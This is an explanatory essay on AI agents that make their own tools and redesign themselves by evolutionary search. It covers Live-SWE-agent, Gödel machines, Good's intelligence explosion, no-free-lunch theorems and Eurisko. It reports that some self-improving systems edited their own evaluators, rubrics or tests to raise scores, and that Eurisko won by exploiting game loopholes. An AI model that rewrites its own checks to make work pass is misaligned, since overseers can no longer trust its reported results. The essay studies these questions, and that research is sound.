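# Can AI agents choose their own tools and improve their own designs by evolutionary search?

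## What it means for a machine to choose tools and redesign itself

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, and a self-improving agent also changes its own tools, instructions or code to do better on later tasks. Most agents today consist of a language model (a neural network that produces text, including program code) and a scaffold, the ordinary software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and workflow. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, such as a file editor, a search engine or a test runner. Human engineers have written most scaffolds, but language models can now write software too, so researchers have begun to let agents do part of this work. They often use evolutionary search, in which the system produces variants of a design, scores them with a test, and uses the better ones as the starting point for more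 variants.

People often confuse three claims about such systems: that a machine can find a better design for something, that it can improve its own design, and that each improvement makes the next one easier. A program can discover a faster sorting routine without changing itself, and an agent's eleventh improvement to itself may be harder than its tenth.

### Four abilities

A coding agent that fixes bugs in other people's software might have two tools for editing files, both supplied by its designers: `sed`, a standard command that replaces text, and a structured editor. Choosing the better tool for each repair is the least demanding of the four abilities, because the agent only has to predict reasonably well which of a few supplied tools will work.

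Making a new tool is harder than choosing one because there is no list to pick from. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent only a command line and reminded it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent wrote its own file editor, which prints a warning when the text it is supposed to replace is not in the file. In the same situation, `sed` changes nothing but still returns a success code, so the agent may carry on as if it had made the repair. While fixing another bug, the agent wrote a reader for MARC files, a format for publication records. Xia and colleagues argue against making every tool in advance, because the need for a MARC reader became clear only during the work and a long list of tools can mislead an agent.

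If the coding agent installs the new editor in its own scaffold, so that every later task begins with it, the agent has changed its own design. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws roughly the same boundary, counting an update as self-evolution if it follows from the agent's own experience and has a lasting effect on its behaviour. A bad tool used once spoils one repair, but once installed it can spoil all the later ones, including the agent's later attempts to edit itself.

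The most demanding ability is rewriting the procedure the agent uses to improve itself. Suppose an agent reads the record of its latest failure and proposes one edit. It could rewrite that routine to compare fifty failures and look for a common cause before changing any code, and every later change would then come from the new routine. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in a single program where the meta agent's own code can also be edited. In many other systems, the designers hard-code how to diagnose failures, which edits to propose and how much to search, so *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) classes these systems as self-improving but not recursively so.

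### What can change and what usually stays fixed

Gao and colleagues write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where Γ is the architecture or control flow, ψ the language model, C the context (prompts and memory) and W the set of tools. A self-evolving strategy is a function *f* that takes the system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback *r*, and returns a new system:

Π′ = *f*(Π, τ, *r*)

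Installing an editor changes W, and rewording the instructions changes C. The formula uses the same *f* at every step, but an agent that rewrites its own way of finding faults is in effect changing *f*.

The scaffold depends on the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training sets), the training method and the chips. An agent could in principle propose changes to any of these, but testing them takes far more resources than testing a change to the scaffold. Testing a new prompt takes a few runs, while testing a new training method requires a training run, and testing a new chip requires a factory to make it.

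Evolutionary search mostly changes the prompts and code around a large language model, and seldom the model's parameters. Engineers train those parameters mainly by gradient descent. They compute, for all parameters at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the model's error, shift every parameter slightly that way, and repeat. A test score gives much less guidance, because it is one number for a whole candidate. But evolutionary search can use such scores to improve prompts and program code, which have no gradient to follow because a line is either in the program or not.

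There are exceptions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned all the parameters of billion-parameter language models with evolution strategies. This method perturbs the parameters at random, scores each perturbed copy, and moves the model in the direction of the average perturbation, weighted by score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used the method to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576 variants, though they too describe gradient methods as the usual choice for large models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tuned with evolution strategies lost abilities they had before.

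Experiments on scaffolds typically leave the model's parameters unchanged. Xia and colleagues changed neither the model nor the loop that runs the agent. The evaluator, which is the test or program that scores a candidate, usually stays fixed too. This matters more, because a system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score by making the test easier. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and classified nearly all of them as "bounded self-refinement", their term for improvement against a fixed external evaluator. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found 14 in which the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests.

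### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search is modeled on biological evolution. It starts with at least one design and a way of scoring designs. *Variation* produces a changed copy of an existing design, the parent. *Inheritance* means the copy keeps everything the change did not touch, so earlier gains carry over. *Evaluation* gives the copy a score, and *selection* decides which designs will be parents in the next round. Many systems also keep an *archive* of earlier candidates that can be used as parents later.

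In an invented example, the loop redesigns the coding agent's editor. The editor has four switches, all off at the start: a warning after a failed edit, a view of the surrounding lines, printed line numbers, and editing by line number instead of quoting the old text. The evaluator counts how many of 100 practice repairs the agent completes, and the starting design completes 40. In each generation the search flips one switch at random and keeps the change only if the score rises.

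| Generation | Change tried | Parent's score | Child's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning on | 40 | 48 | Kept |
| 2 | Surrounding lines on | 48 | 55 | Kept |
| 3 | Edits by line number on | 55 | 42 | Dropped |
| 4 | Printed line numbers on | 55 | 52 | Dropped |
| 5 | Warning off | 55 | 46 | Dropped |

Generation 3 fails because the agent now has to count lines itself. Generation 4 fails because the printed numbers end up in the text the agent quotes. The only other single change, switching the surrounding lines off again, leads back to the design that scored 48. The current design is therefore a local optimum, since every design one change away scores lower. Printed numbers and edits by line number work well together, and a design with all four switches on would score 70. The search will never reach that design, because making either change alone lowers the score.

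An archive offers a way out. Suppose the search had stored all six designs scored so far, including the failures, and now picks a parent and a switch at random. Two of the 24 equally likely combinations produce the design that scores 70: adding edits by line number to the 52-point design, or adding printed numbers to the 42-point one. The next proposal therefore has a one in twelve chance of reaching that design, up from zero without the archive. But the search also spends many proposals on poor parents, so designers commonly favour the higher-scoring ones without excluding the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, keeps an archive of this kind. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), this lets promising changes continue along multiple evolutionary paths.

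With four on/off switches there are only 16 possible designs, so independent sampling (drawing fresh designs and keeping the best, with no inheritance between them) would find the best one about once every 16 draws and do about as well as evolution. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ designs, and random draws are very unlikely to find the best one. Inheritance helps in large spaces, provided that good designs tend to resemble other good designs. If a parent's score doesn't help predict its offspring's scores, evolution has no advantage over independent sampling.

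### Blind and informed variation

In the example, the switches flip at random. Biological mutation is random in the same way, and so was mutation in the classic evolutionary programs. Random changes are wasteful when the design is source code, because most of them stop the program from running.

A language model can instead vary a design by reading the editor's code, the scores so far and the log of generation 3, in which the agent miscounts lines. It can then propose printed line numbers and editing by line number together, which crosses the gap without an archive. A blind search could also cross the gap by flipping two switches at once, but it would have to find the right pair among six if there were four switches, and among 4,950 if there were 100.

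Random and informed search differ in degree. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) compares language models with numerical methods such as CMA-ES, which takes random steps but adapts their distribution to earlier results. A language model uses the content of a design as well as its score, and can give a reason for each proposal. That reason is not evidence that the change works, so an external evaluator still has to test it. Informed proposals may also be less varied than random ones, because a model that favours familiar repairs will tend to repeat them. If the proposals are good enough, it is unclear how much selection and inheritance add, and only a comparison with independent sampling can settle this.

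### When improvement is recursive

In recursive self-improvement, gains in an AI system raise its ability to produce further gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) (not the survey with the same main title by Chen, Wang and Qu) defines it in nearly these terms and adds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process could run through a whole research organisation of people, agents, evaluators and computers, so it does not require a single program that rewrites itself.

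*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive gain as helping to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

Suppose the coding agent improves its editor every week and its score climbs from 40 to 70, while its way of finding faults never changes. This is repeated improvement, and it might also be recursive, because the agent edits itself with the same editor and a better one could make the next self-edit easier. The rising score alone does not show whether the improvement is recursive, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng demonstrate with two small models.

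In their "null loop", the system scores a starting design and 25 proposals, none of which is any better, and accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current one. Because the scores contain independent random errors, the *k*th design scored has a 1/*k* chance of looking like the best so far, and the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26, or about 2.9. The system accepts changes and the score curve rises, although nothing has improved. If each of the 100 practice repairs were a coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the expected apparent gain after 99 worthless proposals would be about 12.5 points. The table above assumed exact scores; with a standard deviation of 5 points, a gap of 55 to 52 would mean little. Real loops reuse the same test tasks, so their errors are correlated, and the model is a reference point rather than a bound on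 what happens in practice.

In the other model, the gains are real. Design A is hard to improve, so any procedure adds 0.1 to its score, while design B is easy, so any procedure adds 0.8. A run that applies its early procedure to A and its later one to B will show gains growing by 0.7, though the two procedures are equally good. Gains may also shrink as a design nears its ceiling, even while the procedure gets better. A swap test avoids both problems by applying the earlier and later procedures to the same starting design with the same budget and comparing the results on independent tests. The audit by Chen and colleagues found that 4 of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure had done this. The audit covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. An AI assistant did the first pass of coding, but a separate coder checked these comparisons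 independently. To show that improvement compounds, a study would have to repeat the swap test over several rounds, find growing gains and count all the resources used.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can show, for instance, that a certain kind of machine would only ever make beneficial changes to itself under stated assumptions, but not that any machine we could build meets those assumptions. Early experiments with evolved hardware and software provide evidence on whether a machine can find a better design. They can show that blind variation and a test are enough to produce working designs, but where the search procedure stayed as its programmers wrote it, the results are little evidence of self-improvement.

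Controlled tests of current agents come closest to answering the question, because researchers can give the same model fixed tools in one arm and self-made tools in another. How much a test establishes depends on its design. Researchers can guard against the null loop by using tasks that played no part in selection, and they can rerun the whole search to check whether one run was lucky. They can also check whether plain independent sampling would have done as well on the same budget. To show that the search produced a better improver, they need the swap test. Even a sound result holds only for the tasks and budgets they tried.

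AI companies report on stronger systems and real research work, which academic tests seldom cover. But the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat their measurements. Many of their figures measure participation, such as the share of code that a model writes, and growth in that share does not by itself demonstrate a sustained cycle of improvement. Growth models use assumed or estimated rates, such as how much progress extra research effort yields and how quickly further progress gets harder, to calculate whether development would speed up or level off. They identify which quantities an intelligence explosion, the hypothesised runaway form of recursive self-improvement, would depend on. Forecasts add judgements about the values of those quantities, and are only as reliable as the measurements that support those judgements.

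## Theoretical arguments for and against self-redesign

### Building something more complex than the builder

One objection that would rule out self-redesign is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that assembles another machine seems to need a full description of the product as well as rules for putting it together. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1966) contrasted this intuition with the fact that living things descend from much simpler ones. In lectures he gave in 1949, he proposed that an automaton (a self-operating machine) with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler automata, but one above that threshold can build others as complex as itself, or more so.

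His example was a machine floating among a large supply of spare parts. The machine has a constructor A that builds any automaton X from a coded description φ(X), a copier B that duplicates any description, and a controller C. The controller has B copy the description, then has A build the machine described, which uses up one copy. It then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases both. If the description is φ(A+B+C), the machine reproduces itself. If the description is φ(A+B+C+D), where D is any further device, the offspring has a part that its parent lacked.

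The constructor only needs to be able to follow any plan; it doesn't need a built-in plan of anything it builds. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as plain text to copy. This avoids an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions.

Random changes to the description can also persist. An error in the part describing A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but an error in the part describing D produces a working machine that passes on the altered device. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the threshold was about this capacity for inherited variation, since crystals also copy themselves but never become more complex.

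The construction answers the objection, but it doesn't explain where a better design comes from. The parent already carried the description of D, and a random change to D is as likely to make it useless as useful. Von Neumann admitted that he had no proper measure of complexity, by which he loosely meant the ability to do difficult and involved things. He guessed, without a supporting calculation, that the threshold lies in the millions of parts. He also asked whether automata could evolve into more efficient ones, and noted that any answer would mean little until someone defined "efficiency".

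### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good was concerned with design rather than construction. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made in a few sentences can be set out like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
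2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, without the gains shrinking too quickly.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good never states step 4. He goes straight from step 3 to the explosion with the word "unquestionably".

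Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. The small gap is that Good compares the machine with any one person, while large organisations build modern AI systems. A machine could design better than any single engineer but worse than the company that made it, although running many copies might make up the difference. The argument also assumes that somebody builds such a machine. Good thought this more likely than not within the twentieth century, and he guessed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence could become ultraintelligent at about double the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess, and his forecast was wrong, but neither problem affects what would follow if the machine existed.

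The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, so step 3 holds, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each gain instead equals the one before, the total grows without limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), stated the missing assumption as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that an endless series of improvements can still approach a ceiling. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) answer that an intelligence explosion doesn't require unlimited growth, only growth to far beyond the human level. That seems right, but it leaves open how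 high the ceiling is and how long the improvements would take. A later section covers models of diminishing returns, which are meant to estimate both.

Another worry, which Good (1962) himself raised, is that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Three years later, he answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A refusal also matters less if people decide what the machine works on. In a 1959 version of the argument, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one.

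### Rewriting only after a proof

Good's argument contains no procedure by which a program could tell a good rewrite of itself from a bad one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, supplied one. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts, a problem solver that acts in the world and a proof searcher that looks for useful changes to the program's own code, including the code of the proof searcher. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

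u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed from the present time to T

Here *s* is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, *r*(τ) the reward at time τ, T the end of the machine's life, and μ the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and the machine executes a rewrite only once it has proved that, at a given time *t*₁,

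u(switch at *t*₁) > u(do not switch at *t*₁)

The right-hand side is the value of not switching, in which case the machine keeps running its present program, which continues to search and may find something better later. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is worth more than continuing to search. It also has to account for the rewrites that the new program will go on to make. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense, but this is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, so the new program need not be the best possible one.

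Some proofs of this kind would be short. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher. If the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, the machine can prove it's worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option.

Most useful rewrites don't come with a proof that they will help, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove. Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite would help. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either. But engineers routinely adopt changes without proof, after trying them out.

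A lack of suitable axioms is probably the bigger obstacle in practice. Suppose the utility of the coding agent from the previous section is the number of bugs it will repair over the next year. To prove a new editor raises this number, the agent would need axioms about the bugs people will report, and a way to derive how a neural network with billions of parameters will behave when it uses the editor. Nobody knows how to write such axioms in a form that would make the proof feasible.

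Finding the proof could also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-generating programs. With K possible instructions, it gives a program of length *l* about K⁻ˡ of the total time. If there are 10 instructions and the right program is 50 instructions long, the search can take around 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's proof that the searcher has the optimal order of complexity, because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would have to use the original searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

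An alternative is to test rewrites. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm did this by periodically undoing self-modifications that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Some successors of the Gödel machine, described in a later section, also accept changes based on measured results.

The main loss in replacing proof with tests is the guarantee about the future. A test measures how the agent does on a sample of tasks today, while the proof would cover the rest of its life and all later rewrites. A change might gain two repairs on the practice set but damage the routine the agent uses to edit itself, and the damage would only show some rewrites later. A longer test would catch more of this, but as Schmidhuber observes, testing a policy over a whole lifetime would use up the lifetime. Tests also let through some worthless changes, as the null loop showed, and a higher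 score than the parent's doesn't show that switching was better than continuing to search. But tests can find useful changes whose benefit nobody knows how to prove.

### What natural evolution shows

Decades before the Gödel machine, Turing (1950) suggested in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the design of a learning machine could be found by trial. He proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He didn't expect to get a good one at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace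 a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

This scheme searches for a better design, but a person makes the changes. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He expected this in the near future.

Chalmers later used the comparison with evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan and diagnose faults, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Even if it succeeds, the argument supports only the claim that a search can find an intelligent design. Evolution involved no deliberate self-redesign, and nothing in its history shows that an intelligent design makes the next one easier to find.

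Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised two problems in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The less familiar one is observer selection. Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in a hundred, or on one in 10²⁰. If the universe is large enough, there will be observers either way, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Our existence may therefore be very weak evidence about how hard it was for evolution to produce us.

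Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, and the evidence hardly favours either the view that intelligence evolves easily or the view that it rarely evolves. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, and the evidence strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. The self-indication assumption has some strange consequences, such as near-certainty, without looking, that the universe contains vast numbers of observers.

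Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that observer selection distorts less, and found some in octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system, yet octopuses became capable learners. Humans would exist even if octopuses had not, so their learning ability is some evidence that the route from simple nervous systems to complex learning is not extremely improbable. The improbable steps could still have come before the common ancestor, or late in the human line, for example in the origin of language.

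The other problem is cost. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay the evolution of nervous systems. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, with up to a million neurons each, which makes about 10²⁵ neurons. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the total is

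10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

The published figures range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, with the highest coming from the most detailed neuron models. An exascale supercomputer performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

A range of thirteen orders of magnitude is hard to interpret, and the assumptions behind it err in both directions. The calculation leaves out bodies and environments, which evolution also needed. But much of natural selection was for traits like disease resistance, and an engineer could select for intelligence alone and skip most of the history. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that anyone could get intelligence by replaying evolution, but it is much less informative about a search that begins with a trained language model.

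### Why no search method is best everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorems are sometimes cited as a proof that general self-improvement is impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published them in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of designs, a finite set of possible scores, and every function *f* that assigns a score to each design. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be any two search algorithms, and let *d* be the list of scores that an algorithm has seen after testing *m* different designs. Then

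Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂).

Averaged over all scoring functions, every search algorithm is equally likely to produce any given list of scores. On this average, evolutionary search therefore does no better than random search or a search that deliberately builds on the worst designs.

The editor from the previous section, with its 16 possible designs, shows why. If each design simply passes or fails, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible scoring functions. After five tests, whatever the results, 2¹¹ = 2,048 functions still fit the data. Any untested design passes in exactly half of them, so the five results don't help choose the sixth design.

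The theorem assumes every scoring function counts equally and stays fixed during the search. It counts only tests of untried designs and ignores the computing time spent choosing them. If all this held for the tasks an agent faces, rewriting its search procedure would be pointless, because any gain on some tasks would come with an equal loss on others.

The usual reply is that real problems have structure, so the equal weighting is wrong. An editor with one changed switch usually performs much like the editor it came from, whereas under most of the 65,536 functions the two scores are unrelated. The mismatch gets worse as the space grows. With 100 switches, a typical pass/fail function is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries that no shorter program can reproduce, but any evaluator that researchers can run is a fairly short program. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001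 that the result applies to a smaller set of equally weighted functions exactly when shuffling the scores among the designs always produces another function in the set. Practical problems don't meet this condition, because shuffling would destroy the similarity in score between a design and its near copies.

So the theorems are a poor objection to self-improvement on real tasks. They still imply that an improver's search procedure can be better only for some class of problems. An agent that revises its procedure while repairing software may have fitted it to software repair, and experimenters would have to test the procedure on other kinds of tasks to find out.

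### Improvement without a self-rewriting agent

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), described how AI research could speed itself up without a single self-rewriting program like the Gödel machine. AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as proposing network architectures, preparing data, writing code, running training and testing the results. A different AI service could do each job, with a limited task and budget, and add its results to a common stock of methods that later services draw on.

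Suppose one of these services finds a faster way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Every later training run then takes less time, including the one that produces the service's replacement. AI technology has sped up its own development, though no program has changed its own code. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. He thinks it leaves people freer to decide what to develop, because no part of the system needs lasting goals of its own.

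The main objection is that separate services may be less efficient than a single agent, which can apply what it learns in one job to the next. If people have to approve every step, they may become the slowest part of the process, and competition would then push companies to automate the approvals. With enough of this automation, the collection of services would behave a lot like one agent. It's unclear which arrangement would prevail.

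Drexler's version, like Good's, assumes without saying so that better research tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. None of the theory in this section shows how large either effect is. Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can build a more complex one, given a description of it, and the Gödel machine shows that a program could check its own rewrites, given suitable axioms and enough time. Experiments are needed to measure how fast a real agent improves, at what cost, and up to what limit.

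Suppose that one in 20 of an agent's proposals is a real improvement and each proposal costs $50 to test. An improvement then costs $1,000 on average. If the agent rewrites itself and becomes twice as good at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements are half as common, the next one will also cost $1,000 on average.

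## Evolved designs before language models

Long before language models could write software, researchers used evolutionary search to design circuits, antennas, robots and learning programs. In most of these experiments the search procedure never changed. The exception is Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that also rewrote some of its own search rules.

### A circuit without a clock

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and where it sent the result. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied no clock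 and no parts outside the chip. The circuit had to do this with cells that a signal crosses in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than one cycle of the tones.

The search started from 50 random strings. For each one, software configured the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each pitch, and calculated

fitness = (1/10) | k₁ Σ *i*ₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ *i*ₜ (10 kHz tones) |

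Here *i*ₜ is the output voltage added up over tone *t*, and k₁ and k₂ are calibration constants. A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two pitches, regardless of which pitch produced the higher output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents picked by rank and had an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

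The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input to the output, and after about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells mattered, he froze them at constant values and left them frozen if performance didn't suffer. The working circuit needed only 32 cells. Some cells had to stay active even though no chain of wires connected them to the output. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design around such effects because nobody can calculate them for a whole circuit.

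A circuit that depends on such effects can also depend on the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C covered during the search, but made errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on other chips of the same type, though he had not yet tried any. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

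### Testing in simulation

Building every candidate is impractical when the product is an antenna or a robot, so other researchers scored candidates in simulation and built only a few of the best. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) used two evolutionary algorithms to design a radio antenna for a mission of three small satellites. One algorithm evolved a branching set of construction instructions, and the other evolved a list of numbers describing the antenna. The team built the best antenna from each and reported that both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

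Then the planned orbit changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The team revised the evaluators, kept most of the rest and ran the search again. According to a NASA summary in Tech Briefs, they designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of them flew when the satellites launched in March 2006.

This is a practical success, and the quick redesign is perhaps more impressive than the win over the contractor. The comparison was with a single hand-made antenna, and a contractor with the same simulator and more time might have done as well. The method also needs a good simulator. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) found that laboratory measurements matched the simulation well, and they recommend evolutionary design wherever a simulator is fast and accurate enough.

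In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) used simulation to evolve the bodies and controllers of simple robots that push themselves along the floor. The parts were bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. The search started with 200 empty designs, and mutations added, removed or altered parts. A design's score was the distance its centre of mass travelled during 12 cycles of its neural network. Movement usually took several tens of generations to appear, because a robot needs at least a neuron with a changing output and a connection to a motor. After 300 to 600 generations, Lipson and Pollack 3D-printed three of the successful designs and snapped in the motors by hand.

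| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality, adjusted for size (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

All three robots moved as the simulation predicted, but the limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped because the simulated friction was unrealistic. The tetrahedron travelled the shortest distance in simulation but the farthest on a real floor, so selection by simulated distance would have discarded the best of the three. Three robots are too few to say how often this happens.

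### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already written a program called AM that invented mathematical concepts by modifying older ones. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat attributed the decline to AM's heuristics, its rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, which suited sets but not the number theory it had moved on to. In Eurisko, he therefore stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics.

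Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a small case of a program, Eurisko, revising how it makes revisions. One of its rules was to generalise anything that had often worked well. Eurisko applied this rule to a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in H12's test of relevance with an "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was no more often useful, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

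Eurisko became famous through a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later changes. After about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the opponent's 20. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981 and, with a different fleet under changed rules, again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

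Many of the winning ideas were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit, still enough to run the ship. Lenat points out that the aim was to win the game, so a loophole was as useful as an insight into naval warfare.

It is hard to say how much Eurisko contributed to the win, because after every 12 hours or so of running, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He argued that there were far too many possible fleets for a systematic or random search. That is a good argument against drawing whole fleets at random, but not against a simple evolutionary search, and he reported no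 comparison with one for Traveller. In another experiment, he found that simulated animals hardly evolved with random mutations but evolved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, though he gave no figures.

Outsiders could not check any of this for decades because Lenat's files were password-protected until his death. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer has since got Eurisko running almost unchanged, so someone could now attempt the missing comparison.

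The evidence that Eurisko became better at improving things is weak. Lenat says most of the general heuristics from 1981 still held in 1982, and that one of them, which favoured nearly extreme designs, quickly led to a key ship. The search procedure may have improved, but Lenat also had another year of experience, and nobody tested the effect of swapping the old and new heuristics.

Eurisko's results in other fields were mixed. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it produced some novel designs for three-dimensional circuits. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to the field. Eurisko also edited its own program code, for instance by replacing a slow test of equality with a faster, stricter one. A few of these edits helped, but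 most were useless or introduced bugs. Its changes to the code that controlled the whole search always caused bugs.

### High scores for the wrong thing

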